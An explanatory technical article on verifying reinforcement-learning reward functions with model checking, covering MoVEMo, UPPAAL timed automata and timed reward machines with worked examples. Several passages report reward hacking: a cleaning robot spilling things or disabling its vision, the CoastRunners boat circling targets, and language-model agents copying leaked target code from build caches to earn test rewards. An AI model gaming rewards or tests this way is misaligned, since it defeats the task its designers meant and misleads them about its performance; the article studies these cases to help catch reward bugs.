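# Checking a reinforcement-learning reward function against formal requirements before training

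## What a reward bug is and how it can be caught before training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program receives a number rating each action, and over many attempts it shifts towards the behaviour that earns the largest total. The number comes from the reward function, a rule written by a designer. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go, control robots, drive simulated cars and, in recent years, write software.

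A reward bug is a mistake in a reward function, which is itself a program, often a short one. Mistakes matter more here than in most code of that length, because a learner tries an enormous number of behaviours and keeps the ones that score well. If the function gives too high a reward in a situation the designer didn't foresee, training tends to find that situation. Designers often notice the mistake only when they watch what the program has learned to do. Model checking, a technique from software and hardware verification, can find some of these mistakes before training. The designer writes the reward function as a state machine, states its requirements in logic, and runs a tool that searches for violations. *MoVEMo* (Mallozzi, Pardo Jimenez and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a working method for reinforcement learning.

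### The basic terms in one example

In a simple example, a robot cleans a single room. The agent is the robot's control program. At each time step, it observes the state, which is whether the floor is clean or dirty, and picks one of three actions: clean, rest, or tip something over. The action leads to a new state, and the reward function gives a reward, which in this example is 1 for a step in which the robot cleans up a spill and 0 for every other step. The agent's way of choosing actions is its policy, and one run of the task from start to finish is an episode.

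Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ near 0, the agent considers only the current reward, and with γ near 1, it tries to maximize the long-term sum of rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

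Suppose the robot now starts on a dirty floor, in an episode with no fixed end. If it cleans up and then rests, its return is 1. If it keeps cleaning and making new spills, its rewards alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, and its return is 1/(1 − γ²), or about 5.3 at γ = 0.9. The designer's rule therefore gives the mess-making policy more than five times the return. Mallozzi and colleagues use a robot like this to explain reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns high reward without achieving what the designer wanted. In their second version, the robot is rewarded for seeing no dirt and learns to disable its own vision.

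None of this requires cunning on the robot's part. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate that sets how far each experience moves the estimate. If every entry starts at 0 and α = 0.5, the first clean-up raises the entry for cleaning a dirty floor to 0.5. If the robot then knocks over a glass, the entry for spilling on a clean floor becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, while the entry for resting there is still 0. After two steps, the table ranks spilling above resting, although spilling isn't in the designer's rule. Only r in the formula comes from the designer. According to *Deep Reinforcement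 Learning* (2026), a policy optimises the reward that was implemented, even if the designer intended something else.

### Bugs, wrong requirements and failures of learning

Suppose the programmer stores the reward in a variable, sets it to 1 when the robot cleans, and writes nothing for the other actions, assuming they earn nothing. The variable then keeps its old value, so every step after the first clean-up yields 1, whether the robot cleans, spills or stands still. The return is 10 for cleaning once and then doing anything. The designer meant steps without cleaning to earn 0. This is a reward bug, a place where the reward function gives a value its designer did not intend.

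With the mess-making robot, by contrast, the error is in the stated requirement, and the code can be flawless. The designer asked for a reward of 1 per clean-up and got it, but wrongly believed that the number of clean-ups measures how clean the room is.

An agent can also behave badly under a good reward because training was too short, it never tried the right actions, or its sensor readings were garbled. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes causes of failure by their symptoms. A fault in the observations makes learning unstable or impossible. Under reward hacking, the training reward rises but the real measure of the task does not, so the text recommends logging the real measures separately from the reward.

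A check before training can catch reward bugs because the value the code gives and the value the designer says it should give both exist by then and can be compared. It can help find wrong requirements only indirectly. Writing a requirement precisely may lead its author to notice a gap, and a tool can detect that two requirements contradict each other, but a reward function that faithfully meets a mistaken requirement will pass. The check can't catch failures of learning, because no learning has happened yet.

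### Two older cases

The best-documented reward bug is a wrong sign. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to continue a passage of fiction in a positive, happy tone. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and its score r became the core of the reward. (Researchers on language models usually call such a network a "reward model". Here that term means a reward function in the form of automata.) The full reward for a continuation y of a passage x was

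R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

where ρ is the model before this training, π is the model in training, and β sets the weight of the second term. That term, the KL penalty, grows as the new model drifts away from the old one, and so it keeps the text natural.

A code cleanup then flipped the sign of the reward. Ordinarily this would have produced gibberish, presumably because a full reversal also favours drifting away from natural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for that drift, so the model was trained to maximise bad scores while still writing fluent prose. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it finished. They later suggested giving labellers something like the Andon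 cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the line.

A check before training could have worked better than a cord for stopping training once it was under way. The relevant requirement is that, with the penalty held fixed, a higher score r must give a higher reward R. An ordinary test comparing the rewards for one cheerful and one miserable sentence would probably have exposed the fault, so the case doesn't prove that a model checker is necessary. It does show how late people can find such faults, and that checking the original design won't catch a fault that a later edit introduces into the code used for training.

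The same project also had a problem caused by a wrong requirement, with no sign error involved. For a summarising task, the researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on one dataset and 98% on the other, and labellers preferred its output to summaries written by people. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers disagreed with the labellers, because they thought the human summaries were accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

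The other standard case is the boat race, which people often cite as if it were a bug. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most human players aim to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way.

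Everyone involved knew that the reward gave points for hitting targets. Google DeepMind (2020) later described those points as a shaping reward, which gives credit on the way to a goal to make learning easier, and observed that they had changed which policy was optimal. The agent had therefore learned well from the reward it was given. That reward would have passed any check of a requirement such as "hitting a target earns points". It fails a requirement about whole episodes, that no race the boat abandons may earn more than a race it completes. To catch the bug before training, someone has to think of that requirement and tell the checking tool that the targets reappear.

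### Exploited rewards in 2026

Larger models still have this problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers and concludes that such behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. The paper distinguishes two causes: a training signal that the agent can satisfy without doing the task, and an environment that lets the agent break rules the designer took for granted.

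Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, found a reward bug in the environment while training language-model agents to build complete software features. The agents found copies of the target code left in build folders, package archives and caches. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts at that type of task and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. The team removed the copies and protected the test files from tampering. Checking the reward function alone would not have revealed the bug, because it was the environment that exposed the solutions.

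OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case closer to a plain reward bug. A reward meant to encourage a playful style in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality also favoured mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets in OpenAI's audit, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit then spread to responses outside the personality. By the time OpenAI found the cause, its next model was already in training. The missing requirement, that mentioning goblins should not raise the score, is easy to state in hindsight, but hardly anyone would have listed it beforehand. Every method that checks a reward against stated requirements can miss a bug because nobody thought to state the requirement it violates.

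A faulty reward sometimes does very little damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small language models to write programs, with a reward for passing tests. One arm of the experiment used the original, weak tests, about three per task, and the other used a stronger set of about a hundred different tests per task. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. The count predicted well where undeserved reward would later fall (a rank correlation of 0.80). In the main experiment, 47.57% of that reward went to code that was genuinely wrong, yet on new tasks the two arms ended only 0.20 percentage points apart. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so the mild outcome may not carry over to larger models or longer runs. The prediction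 is the more useful finding here because it took little computation and could be made before any training.

### What a model checker does

Zhang's inspection works on samples, so it can miss an important case. Model checking covers every case, but it works on a simplified model.

The model for the cleaning robot is a state machine with two states, Clean and Dirty, and transitions for the robot's actions. Each transition may change the reward. A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks that its transitions can test and reset. Rules that mention duration need these clocks. For example, Mallozzi and colleagues penalise a simulated car that has moved slowly for a while and is probably stuck. The reward model consists of one or more timed automata. Other automata, which form the environment model, produce the signals that the reward model reads.

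A property is a requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system may develop over time. "Making a spill never earns a positive reward" becomes

AG(spill ⇒ reward ≤ 0)

where "spill" is true just after the robot has tipped something over, and AG, short for "always globally", means in every state of every possible run.

The model checker checks whether the property holds. It begins at the starting state and follows every possible transition, recording each new combination of values, until there are no new ones. The robot has two floor conditions, three possible last actions and two reward values, so there are at most twelve combinations once it has begun to act. If one of them breaks the property, the tool reports a counterexample, which is the run that leads there. For the faulty code above, the counterexample starts with a dirty floor and a reward of 0. The robot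 cleans, and the reward becomes 1. It then spills, and the reward is still 1. The bug appears only after an earlier clean-up, so a tester who starts with a clean floor, tips over a glass and looks at the reward will see 0, as intended. A person reading the line of code for spills would see nothing wrong with it either.

The programmer now sets the reward to 0 on the other transitions and runs the tool again, and the property holds. The mess-making policy still earns a return of 5.3 against 1, because the property covers only single steps, while the advantage of making messes comes from the reward accumulated over many steps.

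### The four steps of MoVEMo

Piergiuseppe Mallozzi, Raúl Pardo, Patrizio Pelliccione and Gerardo Schneider, of Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, developed MoVEMo with Vincent Duplessis of ENSICAEN, an engineering school in Caen. They presented it in 2018 at the second IEEE International Conference on Robotic Computing.

Mallozzi and colleagues argue for verification indirectly. They open with the hacking robots and cite the boat race, but these are failures of the requirement, which a model checker alone does not repair. Their remedy for hacking is a richer reward function, one that includes more of the designer's knowledge of the task and uses several sources of reward instead of one. But a richer function is a longer program, which makes it harder to spot mistakes or to be sure that the final values match the designer's intentions. Verification makes the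 complicated function trustworthy enough to use, though the designer still has to make sure it is complicated in the right way.

The method has four steps: model, verify, enforce and monitor. The designer carries out the first two. To model the reward, she draws each goal, such as keeping to the middle of the road or holding a certain speed, as a separate automaton in UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata. Each state carries its own reward, and the method combines the rewards from all the automata into the single number that the agent receives. To verify the model, she writes her requirements as properties and describes each signal the model reads as a simple automaton that produces values within a range. UPPAAL then either confirms a property for all those values or returns a counterexample. She revises the model and repeats the check until she is satisfied.

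Software carries out the enforcing and monitoring steps. In the enforcing step, the automata are translated into a monitor, a program that runs beside the agent, follows the automata and issues the rewards. LARVA, a tool Schneider had helped develop, generates the monitor. In the monitoring step, the same program records which states the agent passes through as it learns. The 2018 version could only record states and issue rewards, and Mallozzi and colleagues were still working on a monitor that would also keep the agent out of dangerous states.

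## Writing the reward function as timed automata

MoVEMo's modelling step turns a list of goals into a set of timed automata that together produce the reward. The rule for a stuck car, for example, needs a clock, because a car that has only just slowed down may be entering a bend.

### The formal definition

Behrmann, David and Larsen (2006), in *A Tutorial on Uppaal 4.0*, define a timed automaton as a tuple of six parts, (L, l₀, C, A, E, I):

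- L is a finite set of locations, the nodes of the diagram, and l₀ is the location where the automaton starts.
- C is a set of clocks. They take real values, start at 0 and all advance at the same rate.
- A is a set of actions. An action sends a signal on a channel (written with "!"), receives one (written with "?"), or is the internal action τ, which involves no other automaton.
- E is a set of edges. Each edge joins two locations and carries an action, a guard and a set of clocks to reset to 0. The guard is a condition that must hold before the automaton can take the edge. It compares a clock, or the difference between two clocks, with a whole number.
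- I gives each location an invariant, a condition on the clocks that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there.

The rule for the stuck car fits this definition. Mallozzi and colleagues write only that the car goes very slowly "for a while", so suppose this means three seconds. The automaton has the locations Moving, Slow and Stuck, starts in Moving, and uses one clock, c. The environment model sends "slow" when the car drops below some speed and "fast" when it speeds up again.

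| From | To | Action | Guard | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Slow | slow? | none | c |
| Slow | Moving | fast? | none | none |
| Slow | Stuck | τ | c ≥ 3 | none |
| Stuck | Moving | fast? | none | none |

Slow also has the invariant c ≤ 3. A state of the automaton is a location together with the clock values, which the definition writes as (l, u). (Papers on rewards often call the locations themselves states.) The automaton can change state in two ways. It can let time pass, going from (l, u) to (l, u + d), if the invariant of l holds throughout the delay d. It can also take an edge to a new location l′, if u satisfies the guard and the clock values after the resets satisfy the invariant of l′. One possible run is

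(Moving, c = 0) → (Moving, c = 7) → (Slow, c = 0) → (Slow, c = 3) → (Stuck, c = 3)

Here the car drives normally for seven seconds, slows down, and is still slow three seconds later.

Beginners easily confuse guards with invariants. A guard permits a move, while an invariant forces one. Without the guard, the automaton could jump to Stuck the moment the car slowed down, and if the invariant were missing, it could stay in Slow for an hour and the car would never receive the penalty. Behrmann and colleagues demonstrate the mistake on a small model by replacing an invariant with an upper limit in the guard. The model can then miss the permitted interval and be unable to move again, so the model checker explores runs that the designer never meant to allow.

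A network consists of several timed automata running in parallel. Its state records the location of every automaton and the value of every clock. An edge labelled "slow!" in one automaton and an edge labelled "slow?" in another fire together as a single transition if both guards hold. UPPAAL extends the formal definition with integer variables, functions in a C-like language, and updates, which are assignments executed when an automaton takes an edge. The reward is one of the integer variables.

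Ordinary channels can also distort a reward model, because the sender has to wait until some automaton can receive. If the reward model has no edge for a signal in its current location, the environment can't send that signal, and the check leaves out everything that would have followed. The reward model should observe the car without restricting it, so on these channels it needs a receiving edge for every signal in every location. On UPPAAL's broadcast channels, the sender never waits. Every automaton that is ready receives the signal, and the others miss it.

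### One automaton for each goal

Mallozzi and colleagues tried their method on The Open Racing Car Simulator, or TORCS, in which an agent learns to steer, accelerate and brake. They describe five goals:

| Goal | Locations | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle of the lane | CenterRoad, LimitRoad, LeftOffRoad, RightOffRoad | Distance from the middle of the track, with a larger penalty if the car keeps steering the wrong way |
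| Hold a speed | GoingStraight, Curve | On a straight, the difference from 100 km/h; before a curve, the difference from a lower speed |
| Avoid damage | Normal, Damage | A constant penalty each time the car takes damage |
| Avoid getting stuck | Stuck | A penalty for not moving forward, and encouragement to steer hard |
| Avoid other cars | Several distance bands in each of four automata: Ahead, Behind, Left, Right | A penalty for being close to another car |

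A guard can involve a lot of calculation. The car has 19 sensors that measure the distance to the track boundary, and the guard on the edge into Curve calls a function that uses these readings to determine whether there is a bend ahead.

This description implies eight automata, one for each of the first four goals and four for the other cars, but Mallozzi and colleagues report six, with 21 states in total. They also say the speed goal has three states but name only two. The count may be lower because the check left out some or all of the automata for other cars. The paper's examples of signals modelled for the check include lane position, speed, angle and damage, but not the sensors that detect opponents. The discrepancy leaves it unclear which parts of the reward UPPAAL checked.

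A location in UPPAAL has no output value, so the designer has to store its reward in a variable and change it on the edges. If the reward varies within a location, the location needs an edge back to itself that recalculates the reward at each new reading. Without such an edge on LimitRoad, the variable would keep its value from the moment the car entered, even if the car drifted further from the middle of the track while staying in that location. The cleaning robot's faulty code had the same bug.

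Mallozzi and colleagues do not give the formula that combines the rewards from the different automata. The obvious choice is a sum, possibly with weights. If the lane automaton gives 5, the speed automaton 3 and the damage automaton −2, the unweighted sum is 6, so a car that has just hit something still receives a positive reward for that step. If the designer wanted every collision to give a negative reward, the bug is in the relative sizes of the rewards rather than in any single automaton.

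The goals also depend on one another. When another car is on the right, the middle of the lane may be the wrong position, so the reward model favours driving further to the left. Mallozzi and colleagues write that they do not need to verify the properties again for this case because the UPPAAL model already contains the adjustment. This is true only if the model they checked also contained the automata that detect other cars.

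### A small example with a fault in it

To introduce the method, Mallozzi and colleagues use a much simpler reward function. The agent should receive 1 if a reading x is at most 20 and −1 if it is higher. The model has one automaton for the reward, one for the environment, and a channel called "event" between them. Each edge has a label of the form action / guard / update:

- Reward automaton, from s₀ to s₁: event? / x ≤ 20 / reward := 1
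- Reward automaton, from s₀ to s₁: event? / x > 20 / reward := −1
- Environment automaton, from s′₀ to s′₁: event! / no guard / x := environment.x

The environment is meant to deliver a new reading before the reward automaton compares it with 20 and sets the reward. However, according to UPPAAL's documentation, two edges can fire together only if both guards hold in the state before the transition. The sender's update then runs, followed by the receiver's. The guards therefore compare 20 with the old value of x.

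Suppose x and the reward both start at 0 and the new reading is 25. UPPAAL evaluates the guards while x is still 0, so only the edge for a reward of 1 is enabled. The environment's update then sets x to 25, and the reward automaton's update sets the reward to 1 when it should be −1. If the model ran in a loop, each reward would be one reading late. For the readings 5, 25, 30 and 10, the correct rewards are 1, −1, −1 and 1, but the model would give 1, 1, −1 and −1.

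Behrmann and colleagues described this problem twelve years earlier. They say the guard of the receiving edge is the intuitive place for a condition on a value being passed, but warn that this "will not work as expected".

Mallozzi and colleagues give two properties and state that the model satisfies both:

AG(reward = 1 ∨ reward = −1)

AG(x > 20 ⇒ reward < 0)

With the starting values above, the model violates both requirements. AG covers the initial state, where the reward is 0, so the requirement that the reward is always 1 or −1 fails there. Starting the reward at 1 or −1 fixes this. The requirement that a reading above 20 gives a negative reward fails after the transition, when x is 25 and the reward is 1. Changing the starting value of the reward can't fix this, because the transition overwrites it.

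If x started at 30 and the reward at −1, both properties would hold for a single event even though the reward function was wrong. A new reading of 5 would produce a reward of −1, because the guard would test the old value, 30. The properties would not catch this error because neither covers readings of 20 or less.

The property about readings above 20 does not hold, although Mallozzi and colleagues write that it is easy to see that it does. UPPAAL would find the counterexample at once. The fault is in a teaching example, so it doesn't prove that the driving model has the same problem. It could also make the checked reward differ from the one used in training, because the guards in the monitor that LARVA generates can use the data that arrive with an event. If the monitor compares the fresh reading with 20, it gives −1 where the UPPAAL model gives 1.

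A handshake in two steps repairs the model. The environment first delivers the reading, and the reward automaton then decides what it is worth. The environment now stays in one location and repeats its edge, event! / no guard / x := environment.x. The reward automaton has three locations, called Wait, Decide and Issued:

- Wait to Decide: event?
- Decide to Issued: x ≤ 20 / reward := 1
- Decide to Issued: x > 20 / reward := −1
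- Issued to Decide: event?

The designer marks Decide as committed. No time can pass while an automaton is in a committed location, and the next transition must leave that location, so a new reading can't arrive before the reward automaton has processed the last one. When the guards compare x with 20, x already holds the new value.

The properties need a change as well. Decide is a reachable state even though the automaton spends no time in it, and there x is already new while the reward is still old. AG(x > 20 ⇒ reward < 0) would fail at that point. The properties should apply only once the automaton has issued a reward:

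AG(Issued ⇒ (reward = 1 ∨ reward = −1))

AG((Issued ∧ x > 20) ⇒ reward < 0)

Both hold in the repaired model for any starting values because the automaton can reach Issued only by setting the reward according to the current x.

A shorter repair for this small function is a single unguarded receiving edge that sets the reward to 1 or −1 with a conditional expression. The sender's update runs before the receiver's, so the expression uses the new x. The handshake is more useful when the reading determines the next location, as it does in the lane automaton. With several goals, the environment can broadcast each reading to all the automata, which then evaluate it one after another. The combined reward is meaningful only when all of them have reached Issued, so any property about it has to include that condition.

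### Rewards that rise and fall over time

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) combines three goals in one automaton. Its variables sa, pr and co hold the rewards for safety, progress and comfort. Each location sets the rate at which the variables change, so they work as running totals, whereas MoVEMo assigns a value at each step.

The automaton starts in S1, where the car drives normally and all three rewards rise at a rate of one. If the car comes too close to an obstacle, the automaton moves to S4, where the safety reward, sa, falls and the other two stay constant. In S3 the progress reward falls because the car is getting further from its destination. In S2 the comfort reward falls because the car is accelerating or turning too sharply. Safety takes priority over progress, and progress over comfort, so a car that brakes hard too close to an obstacle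 puts the automaton in S4, and its comfort reward does not fall. This order reduces the eight combinations of the three yes-or-no conditions to four locations.

If a car drives normally for seven units of time, each reward reaches 7 and the sum is 21. If it then spends three units too close to an obstacle, with sa falling at a rate of one, the rewards become 4, 7 and 7, and the sum falls to 18. Gu explains that nothing rises in S4 so that the accumulated rewards cannot outweigh the penalty for unsafe behaviour. This prevents the car from earning progress while it is in danger, but the 21 it had already earned still counts, so the reward from a long safe drive can still outweigh the penalty for a short dangerous stretch.

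A more serious weakness is that a collision can increase the safety reward. S4 has an edge back to itself for a collision, which divides sa by a large number such as 100. If sa is 4, the collision reduces it to 0.04, as intended. But if the car has been too close to others for so long that sa has fallen to −50, the division raises it to −0.5, so the agent gains 49.5 by crashing. Subtracting a fixed amount instead avoids the problem. Gu points out that the edge is unnecessary if the designer first computes a safety shield, which restricts the agent to actions that can't lead to a collision.

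A property such as "a collision never raises the safety reward" would expose the mistake, but UPPAAL can't check it directly on Gu's three reward variables. These are hybrid clocks, continuous variables whose rate of change the designer can set. They can't appear in guards or invariants, and UPPAAL leaves them out of its exhaustive search. Ordinary decimal variables don't help, because UPPAAL can't exhaustively search a model that contains them. Gu therefore writes the one query about the size of the rewards with whole-number copies of the three variables. Gu's models store decimals as whole numbers by multiplying them by a fixed factor, so that 2.12 becomes 21200. The designer must then ensure that the copies follow the originals closely enough for the result to apply to both.

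### Timed reward machines

Researchers in reinforcement learning developed a similar structure by adding clocks to reward machines. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that gives rewards according to the history of events, for example only when a robot has fetched a parcel and then delivered it. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, December 2025) defines a timed reward machine as a tuple (U, u₀, F, Δᵤ, Δᵣ). U is the set of locations, u₀ is the starting location, and F is the set of locations where the task ends. Δᵤ contains the edges, each with the events that trigger it, a guard on the clocks and the clocks to reset. Δᵣ contains the rewards, which can belong to a location or an edge and can also depend on the state of the environment. If two edges leave the same location on the same events, their guards can't overlap, so the machine is deterministic.

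The tuple has no invariants. In UPPAAL, an invariant limits how long an automaton may stay in a location. Here the agent makes that decision, because each of its actions is a pair (d, a), which means "wait for d units of time, then do a". The action itself takes one more unit. If the agent makes its i-th decision at time tᵢ, the return is

G = Σ γ^tᵢ × (edge reward + location reward)

The location reward accumulates during the wait. With whole-number clocks, a wait of d units at rate ρ gives a total reward of ρ(1 + γ + … + γ^(d−1)). With real-valued clocks, the sum becomes an integral equal to ρ(1 − γ^d)/(−ln γ).

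Roy and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves through four environment states, from s₀ to s₁, s₂ and s₃. Moving into s₁ earns 5 and moving into s₃ earns 10. Waiting costs 2 per unit of time in s₀, 1 in s₁ and 4 in s₂. They compare two trajectories with the same actions and the same total waiting time. In both, the agent first waits two units in s₀. It then spends one more unit waiting, either in s₁ or in s₂. With whole-number clocks and γ = 0.9, the returns are:

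- waiting in s₁: 5 − 2(1 + 0.9) − 0.9³ × 1 + 0.9⁵ × 10 ≈ 6.4
- waiting in s₂: 5 − 2(1 + 0.9) + 0.9⁴ × (10 − 4) ≈ 5.1

Real-valued clocks give about 6.6 and 5.4. A reward machine without clocks or waiting times would treat the trajectories as identical because they contain the same events in the same order.

Both trajectories reach s₃ at time 6, but the final 10 points are multiplied by 0.9⁵ in one case and 0.9⁴ in the other, because the formula discounts an action's reward according to when the agent starts the wait before it. Waiting just before a rewarded action therefore doesn't reduce the value of that reward, while waiting earlier does. In this example, waiting at the last moment adds about 0.66 to the discounted reward, too little to make up for the larger penalty for waiting in s₂. If the penalty were the same everywhere, the agent would do better to wait at the last moment. A designer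 who uses this formula should know about this preference, because the drawing of the machine doesn't show it.

The type of clock can determine whether the agent can achieve a positive return. In another of their examples, the agent has to wait for more than zero but less than one unit of time. With real-valued clocks, it can wait 0.1 units and obtain a return of about 11.13. Shorter waits bring the return closer to 11.3 without reaching it, so there is no best policy. With whole-number clocks, the agent can't wait for a fraction of a unit, and no policy achieves a positive return.

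Roy and colleagues built timed reward machines for learning, and their method does not test whether the rewards match the designer's requirements. Their algorithm is a form of Q-learning whose table has one entry for each combination of environment state, machine location, clock values, and chosen wait and action. It keeps the table finite by treating all clock values above the largest number in any guard as equal. To check a timed reward machine in UPPAAL, the designer would have to model the environment as automata, convert the rewards to whole numbers, and add a time limit wherever the agent must not wait forever.

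### Choosing a form

Separate automata are easier to read and to test one goal at a time, and they suit goals that don't interfere with each other. However, the number of possible combinations grows multiplicatively. Automata with four locations for lane, three for speed and two for damage have nine locations in total but up to 24 combinations, and the tool has to check each one that can occur. When one goal should override another, a single automaton with an explicit order of priority is safer than several automata whose penalties must be balanced. A designer can also mix the two forms, using one small automaton to control which of the others count at any moment.

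Putting a reward on a location instead of an edge can change what the agent learns. The cleaning robot's reward for each clean-up is on the edge from Dirty to Clean, so the robot gained by spilling things. If it instead earns 1 for every step that ends in Clean, then at γ = 0.9, cleaning once and then resting is worth 10, while repeatedly making and cleaning up messes is still worth about 5.3. The robot no longer gains by spilling things, but it may again gain by disabling its vision if the automaton relies on its camera.

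A good rule is to put rewards for lasting conditions on locations and rewards for single events on edges. The damage goal in MoVEMo is easy to get wrong because taking damage is an event, but the model represents it with a location. If the automaton stays in Damage for ten steps after one collision and each step brings the penalty, the car is penalized ten times.

Among the five driving goals, only being stuck clearly needs a clock. If training runs in fixed steps, a whole-number step counter can replace the clock, but the tool then has to distinguish every value of the counter, which means 300 values for three seconds at a hundred steps per second. With real-valued clocks, UPPAAL groups values that behave alike. A property that holds in every state for all real-valued timings also holds when everything happens at whole steps, provided the training program makes its transitions at times the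 model allows. A program that updates only every two seconds would break that condition for the stuck car, because its clock would go from 2 to 4 and the car would still be in Slow after the time by which the model requires it to leave.

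## Modelling the signals the reward reads

A reward automaton stays in its current state until another automaton sends it a signal. If a designer loads only MoVEMo's lane automaton into UPPAAL, nothing sends the event it waits for, and the search ends at the starting state. A property such as "leaving the road never earns a positive reward" then holds only because the car never leaves the road in this model.

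The designer has to add an environment model that supplies the position, speed and other signals the reward reads. The result of the check depends on this model as much as on the reward. The check can miss a bug if the model leaves out signals that occur in reality, and it can report a fault in a sound reward if the model produces impossible ones.

### Free signals on a grid

Mallozzi and colleagues modelled only the signals that the reward uses, with no track or laws of motion in the environment. Each signal has a lower bound, an upper bound and a step size, and it can take any value on the resulting grid at any reading.

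They don't publish their bounds or steps, so the numbers here are only an illustration:

| Signal | Range | Step | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position across the road (edges at −1 and 1) | −2 to 2 | 0.2 | 21 |
| Speed | 0 to 200 km/h | 5 km/h | 41 |
| Angle to the track | −90° to 90° | 10° | 19 |
| New damage since the last reading | no or yes | none | 2 |

This gives 21 × 41 × 19 × 2 = 32,718 combinations of inputs, before counting the locations of the reward automata and their clocks. Halving the first three step sizes raises the number to 245,754. The range of angles can stop at 90° because an episode in MoVEMo ends when the car is perpendicular to the track. The range of positions has to extend beyond the edges of the road, or the check would never reach the two off-road locations.

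In UPPAAL, a single edge can produce all four signals. The designer can label the edge with a "select" statement such as `p : int[-10,10]`, which sets `p` to any whole number in that range. The edge's update then stores `p` as the position, in units of 0.2. *Random numbers in UPPAAL* (Marius Mikučionis, 2024) explains that an exhaustive search has to follow every value rather than draw one at random. A long list of values therefore quickly leads to state-space explosion, in which there are too many states to explore.

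Any combination of inputs can follow any other, so 32,718 combinations allow about 1.07 billion changes from one reading to the next. Resetting the model's signals to fixed values after each reward avoids most of these changes, because every round then starts from one of a few states and the search follows only 32,718 changes from each.

The MoVEMo reward depends on more than the four signals. Its penalty for steering the wrong way also uses the agent's last steering action, and its guard for bends uses the 19 distance sensors. Even with only five values per sensor, there would be 5¹⁹ combinations, about 19 trillion. A designer could replace the sensors with one yes-or-no signal, "bend ahead", which would only double the number of input combinations. But the check would then not cover the function that detects bends, so it would miss any bug in that function. Mallozzi and colleagues don't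 explain how they handled steering or the distance sensors.

### Faults between the grid points

Suppose the designer wants the speed reward to be negative below 90 km/h but types 88 in the guard. A car at 89 km/h then gets a positive reward. The grid contains 85 and 90, and the reward is correct at both, so UPPAAL reports that the property holds. The check covers only the inputs on the grid, although Mallozzi and colleagues describe it as covering all possible inputs.

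A finer grid would find this fault, but a better-placed one needs fewer points. The designer can include every number that appears in a guard or a requirement, plus one value from each interval that these numbers separate. Here the speeds 87, 88, 89, 90 and 91 are enough. They represent all other speeds if the reward is constant within each interval and every guard compares a single signal with a fixed number. MoVEMo's speed reward varies with the size of the error, so it would need more points or a separate argument about the formula.

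Another remedy is to use the same grid in training. The monitor rounds each reading to the nearest grid value before it calculates the reward, so it uses only values that the check covered. The check's result then applies to the rounded speed, which can differ from the true speed by up to 2.5 km/h.

### Free signals or a model of the car's motion

With free signals, the simulated car can be on the left verge at one reading and on the right verge at the next. A model that allows everything the real system can do, and more, is called an over-approximation. If an "always" property holds for every sequence of free signals, it also holds for the real sequences, provided the grid covers the real values. It also holds for any policy the agent might learn, because the check does not depend on how the agent drives.

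A failed check is harder to interpret. Suppose the lane automaton gives a bonus each time the car moves from LimitRoad into CenterRoad, and the designer requires that the car can't receive it twice within a second. UPPAAL returns a counterexample in which the car jumps between the edge and the middle of the road every hundredth of a second. No car can move that fast, so the counterexample is a false alarm.

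The designer limits the change in position to one grid step per reading and runs the check again. The new counterexample, which the impossible first one had hidden, alternates between the two grid points on either side of the border between the locations. A real car at the border could produce this sequence, because a drift of a centimetre can be enough to change its rounded position. The bonus therefore rewards the car for going back and forth, much as the cleaning robot was rewarded for making messes.

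Each such limit is an assumption about the real system, and a wrong one can hide bugs even if it seems reasonable. For example, letting the speed change by only one step per reading rules out a car that hits a wall and stops at once. The check would then skip the moment when the damage penalty matters most.

Some properties ask whether a suitable run exists. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* defines E<> as "some path contains a state where the condition holds" and E[] as "on some path, the condition holds in every state". A[] is the tool's notation for AG. With free signals that cover the real ones, the results carry over as follows:

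| Result with free signals | Consequence for the real signals |
|---|---|
| An "always" property passes | It holds |
| An "always" property fails | There is a bug or a false alarm |
| A "there exists a run" property passes | The run may be impossible |
| A "there exists a run" property fails | No such run exists |

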